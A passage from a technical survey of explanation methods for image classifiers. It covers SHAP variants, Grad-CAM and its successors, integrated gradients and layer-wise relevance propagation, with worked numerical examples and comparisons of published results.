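| Deep SHAP | White-box | Treats the network as linear between small components | One value per pixel and colour |
| FastSHAP | Black-box, plus training pictures | Trains a second network to predict the values | One value per region |

A negative value means that the region lowered the score. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a network that detects brown hair. For a person with black hair, the negative values lay over the hair.

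SHAP's partition explainer halves the image along its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces. It computes Owen values, which are Shapley values with a restriction on the order in which regions are added. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that other blocks join "all or nothing", while the members of a region's own block join one at a time. The Owen values within a block still add up to the block's own Shapley value, as *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains.

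The restriction can change the result. For example, suppose a detector returns 1 if the eyes, mouth and jawline are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the picture is divided so that the eyes are in the upper half and the mouth and jawline are in the lower half, each half gets 1/2. The eyes then get 1/2, and the mouth and jawline get 1/4 each. The eyes appear twice as important as the mouth or the jawline only because of where the picture was divided.

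According to the SHAP documentation, this restriction makes the computation needed for an exact result grow with the square of the number of regions instead of exponentially. Rashid and colleagues calculate that splitting the whole picture five levels deep takes 682 runs and yields 32 rectangles. Each further level roughly quadruples the number of runs, so reaching single pixels everywhere is impractical. The software therefore works within a set number of runs and uses them to split the most important blocks, which gives fine detail in some places and large uniform rectangles in others. A contributor to the code argues on GitHub that, with more than one level of blocks, the method computes the Winter value and not the Owen value.

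Gradient SHAP picks a baseline from a set of background pictures and a random point on the straight line between that baseline and the picture being explained. It computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the picture and the baseline, and averages over many such draws. The result estimates integrated gradients averaged over baselines. Idé and Abe (2023) argue in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that this average is equivalent to the Shapley value. The two agree for the function xy, where each input gets half, but not for xy². If both inputs have a baseline of 0 and a value of 1, the gradient method assigns 1/3 to x and 2/3 to y, while the Shapley value is 1/2 for each.

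**Deep SHAP** is Lundberg and Lee's extension of DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through the network. It first computes exact Shapley values for small components. Suppose a pooling window holds the values 5, 4 and 0, the baseline is zero, and the window outputs the largest value, 5. The first input adds 5 if it appears before the second and 1 if it appears after, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The second input's Shapley value is 2 and the third's is 0. Deep SHAP divides each Shapley value by the input's distance from its baseline, which gives multipliers of 3/5 and 2/4 for the first two inputs. It then multiplies these multipliers from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. This chaining makes the pixels' Shapley values approximate.

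Lundberg and Lee also gave 52 people this calculation as a story about three men who win money based on the highest score among them. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. This suggests that people find SHAP's way of dividing the money fair in a simple case, but it is little evidence about heatmaps.

FastSHAP does the slow computation in advance by training a second network to predict Shapley values. It trains this network on many pictures with random regions hidden, minimising Kernel SHAP's weighted error, so it doesn't need exact Shapley values for training. The trained network then explains a new picture in a single pass, but its predictions can be wrong for pictures unlike those it was trained on.

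A report that uses SHAP should therefore name the version, the regions, the baseline and the number of runs, and state whether the values explain a logit or a probability. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) compare their method with "SHAP" and, separately, with several named variants. They say that the running time of plain SHAP grows exponentially with the number of pixels, yet in their measurements it rose only from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds while the number of pixels grew 64-fold. The "SHAP" they ran was therefore an approximation, but their list of comparison methods does not identify which one.

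### Regions that follow the picture

Recent work on SHAP for images has tried to replace the Partition explainer's rectangles with regions that fit the objects. ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, builds the hierarchy from the bottom up, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions with the lowest combined score for colour range, area and perimeter. It then splits the resulting tree from the top, as the Partition explainer does. Colour matters most in the score. Leaving it out reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%, compared with 4% for leaving out the perimeter.

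A comparison of the two hierarchies used 574 photographs, a ResNet-50 and a grey baseline. ShapBPT's explanations overlapped better with the objects, and only Grad-CAM came close. In the faithfulness tests, the rectangles did slightly better when pixels were revealed in order of importance, while ShapBPT did slightly better when pixels were removed in that order.

Overlap with the object measures localisation, so Rashid and colleagues added a test with a known answer. They replaced the network with a formula that returns the visible fraction of the object, which makes the score depend only on the object. ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget. However, the formula contains no interactions, and the choice of blocks changes the values most when there are interactions. The test therefore shows that ShapBPT finds outlines with fewer runs, but not that it divides credit better inside them.

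In one study, 20 participants each ranked maps for four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the Partition explainer in 6%. People may simply prefer clean outlines, as with DSEG-LIME.

Zhou and colleagues form their regions from detected edges and merge neighbours that individually produce similar class scores. On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, their maps had a mean overlap with the object of 0.338, against 0.278 for plain SHAP. Plain SHAP scored higher, 0.615 to 0.471, when they compared the maps with boxes around the objects. Both papers support using regions that follow the image's content if sharp outlines matter, but the explanations still depend on the baseline.

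### Pictures the classifier never saw

Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley methods explain a model using its behaviour on inputs that don't occur in reality. For example, if a data set contains two measurements and their product, replacing only the product creates an impossible record. The model learned nothing about such records, but its outputs for them affect the explanation. Greyed photographs raise the same problem. Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier labelled many of them as jigsaw puzzles.

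The problem is arguably worse for Kernel SHAP than for LIME, because its symmetric weights give almost empty pictures as much importance as almost complete ones. It also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated illegally on real data. The models behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made them look fair.

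One reply is to fill the hidden part of the image with content that fits the visible part, as Lundberg and Lee's definition requires. Kumar and colleagues credit Aas, Frye and their co-authors with methods for generating such content. Generating it requires a second model of how the parts of the data relate, so the explanation also depends on that model.

### Correlated regions

Realistic filling also changes the Shapley values when one region can be predicted from another. Suppose an inpainting network can rebuild the jawline whenever the background is visible, and the background whenever the jawline is visible. A picture with only the background uncovered now scores 0.5 because the network fills in the jawline. If the empty picture still scores 0.1, the Shapley values change as follows.

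| | Grey filling | Perfect inpainting | Perfect inpainting, jawline and background as one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| Jawline | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.5 for both together |
| Background | 0 | 0.233 | |

SHAP assigns value to the background even though the detector ignores it, and the mouth's value rises above the jawline's. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that adding a redundant input changes the values of all the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

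Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Merrick and Taly, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, consider it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the model. Adler and others want such credit because it can reveal that a model relies on a proxy for something it should not use. The disagreement is over whether an explanation should describe only the classifier or also its data. For finding out which pixels a detector uses, a fixed baseline is the better choice, even though it produces unnatural pictures.

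Another option is to group correlated regions. Treating the jawline and background as one region restores the original values of 0.3 and 0.5, as the last column shows. The SHAP documentation recommends the Partition explainer for this reason, but the benefit depends on correlated regions sharing a block, which happens only by chance when the image is cut into rectangles without regard to content.

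Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that the dummy property itself fails for pixels, but their example can't occur with exact Shapley values. In it, no single pixel in a patch affects the score because its neighbours make up for it, so every pixel gets about zero although the patch as a whole matters. But if hiding the whole patch changes the score, then hiding its pixels one after another must change it at some step, and efficiency ensures that the change appears in the total. In practice, thousands of pixels then share the credit, and each share is tiny and hard to estimate.

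### What an average over orders means

Uncovering the mouth always adds either 0.2 or 0.4, so its value of 0.3 doesn't match the effect of any edit to the picture. Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average over so many comparisons is a sensible summary, since people usually explain an event by contrasting it with one particular alternative.

Averaging prevents double counting. Hiding the mouth lowers the score by 0.4 and hiding the jawline lowers it by 0.6, which adds up to 1.0, but the whole face raises the score by only 0.8. The Shapley value splits the interaction between the two regions so that their shares add up to 0.8. It doesn't give the effect of a particular edit, which one can measure by making the edit and running the classifier again.

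Sharing credit among inputs can also hide large differences between them. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs that average zero. Every input then gets the same Shapley value, regardless of the input's size. A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the score. In another of their examples, an input of 1 has a Shapley value of 2, but any change to that input lowers the score.

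*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) use logic to criticize Shapley values. In both, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. By this standard, exact Shapley values can assign zero to a relevant input and a higher value to an irrelevant one. The second paper proves that, for any number of inputs, there are yes-or-no functions for which irrelevant inputs outrank relevant ones.

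The proofs are sound, but they rest on one definition of relevance. An input that is irrelevant under this definition can still change the output for other combinations of inputs. If it never did, its Shapley value would be zero by the dummy property. It is also unknown how often such reversals happen, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves that question to future research. For image classifiers, the objection is a good reason to check a surprising ranking by hiding the top-ranked regions, but a weaker reason to abandon SHAP.

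Shapley values also cannot explain why a prediction is wrong. Idé and Abe point out that subtracting the true answer from a model's output leaves every attribution unchanged, because Shapley values are computed from differences between outputs, and the constant cancels in each one.

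## Explaining an image with Grad-CAM and related activation maps

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps that the network computes for the picture, along with their gradients. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it does not alter the picture, so it needs no segmentation, replacement colour or randomly altered copies.

### The procedure

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and others published in 2016. CAM works only on networks that, like ResNet-50, average each final feature map just before the last layer. It multiplies each map by the last layer's weight for the chosen class and adds up the results. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced these weights with averaged gradients, which are available for any convolutional network. The method has seven steps:

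1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the picture forward through the network and keep the layer's feature maps and the class's logit.
3. Run backward from the logit to get its gradient for every cell of every map.
4. Average the gradients over each map. This average is the map's weight.
5. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together cell by cell.
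6. Set negative cells to zero.
7. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture, scale it to run from 0 to 1, and draw it as a heatmap.

Step 4 gives the weight of map k for class c:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Steps 5 and 6 give the heatmap before enlargement:

Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )

Here yᶜ is the logit, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in a map. ReLU sets negative values to zero.

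Suppose a layer has two maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the class is "cat". The first map responds to a cat's ear and is [4, 0; 0, 0], with a semicolon between the rows. The second responds to a dog on the right and is [0, 2; 0, 2]. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is [2, −0.5; 0, −0.5]. Step 6 sets the negative values to zero, which gives [2, 0; 0, 0].

The evidence against "cat" has disappeared, so the two dog cells now look the same as the bottom-left cell, where neither filter found anything. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. To see the evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradients and repeat the calculation, which gives [0, 0.5; 0, 0.5] here. Printing the sum before step 6 shows both kinds of evidence at once.

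*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and CAM differ only by a constant factor, which the scaling removes. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the map averages, the cells of the unscaled Grad-CAM sum add up to the logit, apart from a constant that the last layer adds for each class. Each cell is therefore a share of the logit, as a SHAP value is a share of the difference from a baseline. The cells no longer add up to the logit once the negative ones are dropped.

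### A coarse grid and the choice of layer

When Grad-CAM uses ResNet-50's final 7 by 7 feature maps, it computes only 49 values for a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels. Interpolation fills in the rest, so the smooth outline of a highlighted area comes from the enlargement. Two details that fall within the same 32 by 32 pixel cell, such as a mouth and part of the jawline on a small face, cannot get separate values. VGG-16 gives a finer grid of 14 by 14.

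Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers separated classes less well. In a ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers, but changed more where the layer's output size changed. They recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between class information and spatial detail. For finer detail, they multiply the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map to produce Guided Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin point out that plain Grad-CAM passed randomisation tests, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights are scrambled, but Guided Grad-CAM failed them.

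Even a coarse map can help expose a spurious cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The model did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps centred on faces and hairstyles. Because a highlighted face could mean that the model was using gender, age or expression, the researchers also looked at its errors, which included female doctors labelled as nurses. They then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set without enlarging it, accuracy rose to 90%.

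The scaling in step 7 can mislead because it stretches every map to the same maximum, regardless of the class's probability. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell below one in a quadrillion, but the Grad-CAM map for that class still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to the noise, but it is also a reason for printing the class probability next to the heatmap.

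### When averaging hides a region

Draelos and Carin identified a fault in step 4. Suppose a layer has one map, [4, 0; 1, 0], and the gradients of the logit are [1, 0; −1, 0]. The top-left cell adds 4 to the logit and the bottom-left cell subtracts 1, which leaves 3. But the gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of zero and returns a blank heatmap, which hides the top-left cell's contribution.

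Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient before summing over the maps:

Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏ ⊙ Aᵏ )

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, the product is [4, 0; −1, 0], which becomes [4, 0; 0, 0] after the negative value is set to zero.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in a single fully connected layer. In such a network, the logit is a weighted sum of the values in the feature map's cells, and HiResCAM displays the terms of that sum. The guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or to earlier convolutional layers. It applies to cells of the feature map, not individual pixels.

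Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same maps for many common networks. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each final feature map before the last layer, so every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, and positive and negative gradients can't cancel when Grad-CAM averages them. Draelos and Carin had to remove this layer of averaging from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to compare the two methods. On the modified networks, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, while HiResCAM's error was zero by definition. Grad-CAM's maps still overlapped slightly more with the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. They tended to be larger and rounder, which helps to cover an object whether or not the network used all of it.

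### What the other successors change

Most of Grad-CAM's successors keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change only how they calculate the weights. The table shows the results of applying six methods to the map [4, 0; 1, 0] from the last example, with the largest cell scaled to 1.

| Method | Weight of a feature map | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | [0, 0; 0, 0] |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | [1, 0; 0.25, 0] |
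| Score-CAM | Class score when the map masks the picture | [1, 0; 0.25, 0] |
| Ablation-CAM | Share of the class score lost without the map | [1, 0; 0.25, 0] |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient, separate for each cell | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| HiResCAM | Gradient, separate for each cell | [1, 0; 0, 0] |

Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM recover the top-left region, but they also highlight the bottom-left cell, even though it lowered the score. They cannot separate the two because each method gives the whole map a single weight.

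Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to explain pictures with several objects of the same class. They imagine three maps of 80 cells that respond to different parts of the picture, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells and a gradient of 1 in each active cell. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region is more than seven times fainter than the largest. Grad-CAM++ aims to give all three regions equal strength. It ignores negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by a factor α before adding them up. The paper derives α from second and third derivatives, but for the version it recommends, which takes the exponential of the logit as the class score, the formula simplifies to

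α = 1 / (2 + g × S)

where g is the logit's gradient at the cell and S is the sum of the map's values. When g × S is small, α is close to 1/2 everywhere, and Grad-CAM++ becomes Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that the two are very nearly the same in practice, and criticises the formula for α as numerically unstable and poorly justified.

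Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their maps on VGG-16 by multiplying each picture by its heatmap, which darkens everything outside the highlight. On ImageNet, the class probability fell by 36.8% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.6% with Grad-CAM. Larger highlights do better on this test because they leave more of the picture visible. In a localisation test on PASCAL VOC, the researchers kept only cells above a quarter of the maximum, and the overlap with the object's box was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. When they included every non-zero cell, the scores were 0.34 and 0.33. The two methods therefore covered similar areas, and Grad-CAM++ mainly made the faint parts brighter.

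Score-CAM weights feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each map to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier on the result. A softmax over all the maps turns the class scores into positive weights, so a map that responds to a competing object gets a small weight rather than a negative one. Ablation-CAM sets one map at a time to zero inside the network and weights it by the fraction of the class score lost, so a map gets a negative weight if removing it raises the score. Both methods run the classifier once per map, which means 2,048 runs for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.

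LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, weights each cell separately, but it sets negative gradients to zero before adding the maps together. If two maps both have a value of 2 in the same cell, with gradients of +1 and −1, HiResCAM returns 0 for that cell and LayerCAM returns 2. LayerCAM therefore shows where a network found evidence for a class even if other evidence cancelled it. Its main attraction is resolution. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, August 2026) explains that LayerCAM also gives reliable maps at earlier layers, so users can combine the detail in those maps with the class evidence from the last layer.

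### Highlights where the classifier cannot see

Applying one weight to a whole feature map can also highlight regions that have no influence on the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which such regions are known. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer before training it on ImageNet. The lowest 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, 24% of its area, therefore cannot affect the class scores. The network chose the correct class for 66.5% of pictures, against 71.5% for the same design without this constraint.

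Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blocked part. In one set they joined two photographs, and in the other they used an image generator to stack one animal on top of the other. They then took the square root of the sum of squared heatmap values in the blocked part and divided it by the same quantity for the whole picture.

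| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are not shares of area. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49%, and Eigen-CAM, which takes the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of class, did no better. The scores of about 20% for Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM represent a much fainter highlight, but the correct score is zero. These three scores differ little compared with the variation between pictures, which had a standard deviation of about 10 points or more.

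This happens because Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight for its whole map. A filter that responds to fur gets its weight from the upper animal, but Grad-CAM also applies that weight to the cells where the filter responds to the lower animal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed that training isn't the cause. They analysed a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the maps, and proved that with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive even in the ignored half, wherever the picture isn't black.

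HiResCAM avoids the problem because the gradients in the blocked rows are zero. LayerCAM was not in the experiment, but its cell weights at this layer would be zero for the same reason. However, HiResCAM left the lower 61% of every picture blank, although only the lowest 24% has no influence on the score. The pixels in between affect the score through cells higher up, whose values depend on a wide area of the picture. Pixels in a blank region of a HiResCAM map may therefore still have affected the score.

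This experiment can't be repeated on the last layer of an unmodified ResNet-50, because the averaging step gives every cell of a map equal weight. For networks like VGG-16, and for earlier layers of any network, a Grad-CAM highlight needs a second check, such as covering the highlighted region and running the classifier again.

### Faithfulness and localisation compared

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the original Grad-CAM for both localisation and faithfulness. To test localisation on ImageNet, they drew a box around the largest area where the heatmap exceeded 15% of its maximum. With VGG-16, the error over the five highest-scoring classes was 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. CAM's error was slightly lower, at 45.1%, but it required a modified network that classified about 3% more pictures wrongly. To test faithfulness, they covered patches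 of 2,510 pictures and compared the changes in score with the heatmaps. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, which was higher than CAM's 0.208 but still weak.

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on activation maps and compared Grad-CAM and its successors only where the methods had gone through the same test. In one comparison on VGG-16, newer methods did not consistently improve both deletion and insertion scores. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. LayerCAM and Poly-CAM, which also combines several layers, improved on deletion and kept strong insertion scores. The review compares localisation by the share of each heatmap's total inside the object's box. LIFT-CAM, which weights the feature maps by approximate SHAP values, came first, and Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also beat Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

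Each comparison comes from a paper that introduced one of the leading methods, Poly-CAM in the first and LIFT-CAM in the second, so independent tests could rank the methods differently. HiResCAM is not among the 57 papers. The review concludes that Grad-CAM remains the most convenient first tool, and that methods without gradients often improve faithfulness or localisation but take more computation.

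The choice of what to explain can matter as much as the choice of weights for the activation maps. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the logits of two similar classes instead of a single logit. This removes features that the classes share, such as the general shape of a bird. Combining it with Grad-CAM, LayerCAM or Score-CAM improved localisation on birds and cars. Finer-CAM works best when the two classes look similar.

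### When the classifier is a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. Its main layers use attention to mix information between tokens and have no convolutional feature maps. Many designs add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and compute the class scores from it alone.

Grad-CAM can run on a vision transformer if the user arranges the patch tokens in a grid. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14 tokens, and each dimension of the token vectors serves as a feature map. If the class scores depend only on the class token, the patch tokens from the last layer, which is the usual choice, have no effect on the scores. Their gradients are then zero and the heatmap is blank, so the user has to take the tokens from before the last attention step.

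Highlighted positions are also less reliable than in a convolutional network, because attention can carry information between any two patches, so a highlighted token may hold evidence from elsewhere in the picture. Displaying the attention weights directly doesn't solve this. Eshghi and colleagues stress that a token can receive high attention without mattering to the final class, and that multiplying attention through the layers ignores the network's other operations.

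The main post-hoc alternative in the review is a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which passes relevance backwards from the class score through the attention layers and skip connections. It outperformed methods based on attention alone, but it needs rules written for each type of component. Other approaches add trained parts. MCTformer uses one class token per class, and Prompt-CAM learns a prompt for each class on top of an existing transformer. These approaches can produce sharp, class-specific maps, but the maps describe the network with the added parts, which may not behave like the classifier the user wants to explain.

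## Explaining an image with gradients, relevance propagation or masks

Gradient and propagation methods continue the backward pass beyond Grad-CAM's coarse grid to the pixels. Masking methods hide parts of the image, as LIME and SHAP do, but most do not fit a linear model to the scores. Five of these methods give the following values for the same prediction by the fake-face detector.

| Method | Mouth | Jawline | Background | Sum |
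|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| RISE | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| Sobol indices | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0 | 1.03 |

### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient gives pixel i the value

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

where S is the class score and xᵢ is the pixel's value. Each pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and the software usually combines them into a single magnitude before drawing the map.

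To apply this to the fake-face detector, let m and j take any value from 0 (grey) to 1 (visible), as if each region could fade in. The score then rises with m at a rate of 0.2 + 0.2j and with j at a rate of 0.4 + 0.2m. When the whole face is visible, the rates are 0.4 and 0.6. They add up to 1.0 instead of 0.8 because each includes the interaction of 0.2 in full.

The method assumes that tiny changes to the image reveal which parts matter, but this assumption fails where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

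A gradient can also be large in places that contribute nothing to the current score. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed gradient maps for a network that plays the video game Breakout. The maps were strongest around the ball rather than on it. According to the researchers, these are the places where the ball's presence would change the network's scores the most.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) traced part of the speckle to filters that move two pixels at a time. If a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves in steps of two, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the weights, so a quarter of the pixels get a gradient of −1 and the rest +1, even in a picture of one uniform colour. Herdt and colleagues replaced such layers with smoother ones trained to imitate them, which lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 only from 76.15% to 76.05%.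 The maps became smoother but not clearly more faithful. For DeepLIFT, a method described below, insertion scores in the hidden layers improved by 2.1% on average, while deletion scores got 11.8% worse. One possible reason is that the original network did rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours.

SmoothGrad reduces speckle by averaging. It adds random noise to the picture n times and takes the mean of the gradients:

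SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Here εₖ is a new sample of Gaussian noise for each copy. The method assumes that variation between the noisy copies is irrelevant to the explanation. For the fake-face detector it returns 0.4 and 0.6 again, because the gradient there changes linearly and the noise averages out. It doesn't solve the problem with flat stretches unless the noise is strong enough to move the input onto the slope, and strong noise produces images unlike the classifier's training data. Users therefore have to choose the noise level and should report it.

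### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat stretches. The method starts from a baseline picture x′, moves in a straight line to the real picture x and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the amount the pixel changed:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the levelled-off function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

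On the fake-face detector, m and j both equal α along the line. The gradient for the mouth is 0.2 + 0.2α, which averages 0.3, and the gradient for the jawline is 0.4 + 0.2α, which averages 0.5. These averages match the Shapley values because both methods divide the 0.2 interaction equally. Integrated gradients does so because the mouth and jawline fade in at the same rate. The Shapley calculation does so because each region is added after the other in half of the orders, and the later one is credited with the interaction. The series expansion that Idé and Abe derive for integrated gradients contains the same split: each variable keeps its own effect and gets half of its interaction with any other variable.

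The two methods agree whenever the score is a sum of products and no region's variable appears more than once in any product, but otherwise they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

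The values add up to the score of the picture minus the score of the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it is the same as efficiency for Shapley values. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and comparing the sum with the correct total shows how accurate the approximation is. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that total, and advise adding steps if it is further off.

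Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total, because other paths from the baseline to the picture also satisfy it. If the mouth fades in completely before the jawline starts, the mouth gets 0.2 and the jawline 0.6, which still add up to 0.8. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that a curved path may lose symmetry, the equal treatment of inputs that play the same role. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four other sets of properties that each single out integrated gradients. The straight line is therefore a well-supported convention, but a user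 has to accept one of those sets to regard it as the only correct choice.

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) causes a more practical problem. A pixel that has the same colour as the baseline gets exactly zero, however much the classifier relies on it. With a black baseline, a jawline in deep black shadow would be blank on the map. The completeness check would not reveal the omission, because the other pixels' values would still add up to the full difference. Running the method again with a white baseline would reveal it.

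Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no sign of any object, such as a black picture or random noise. A low score alone is not enough, because a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", would leave traces of the microscope and the alteration in the map. One can also average the map over many random baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that its values then add up to the picture's score minus the average score of the baselines.

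### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach to dividing the class score among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the score as a quantity called relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

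Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight in neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j received from the layer above. The method assumes that proportional sharing is fair at every neuron and that total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2, 1 and 3 with weights of 2, 2 and −1. The inputs contribute 4, 2 and −3, which add up to 3. If the neuron has a relevance of 6, the first input receives 4/3 of it, or 8. The table shows this basic rule and two common variants.

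| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | 4 | −6 | 6 |
| ε-rule with ε = 1 | 6 | 3 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

An input that feeds several neurons adds up the relevance it receives from each of them.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −5.9, the sum would be 0.1, and the three inputs would receive relevances of 240, 120 and −354. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero, but it loses some relevance, here 1.5 of the 6. The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions. Setting β to 0 keeps the values stable but discards all evidence against the class.

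Analysts often use different rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies the ε-rule to the fully connected layer and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers. Two relevance maps of the same prediction can therefore differ, and readers can conclude little from a map unless they know which rules produced it.

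DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it measures contributions against a baseline. It runs the network on the picture and on the baseline and records how much each neuron's input and output changed between the two. The ratio of these changes is the neuron's multiplier:

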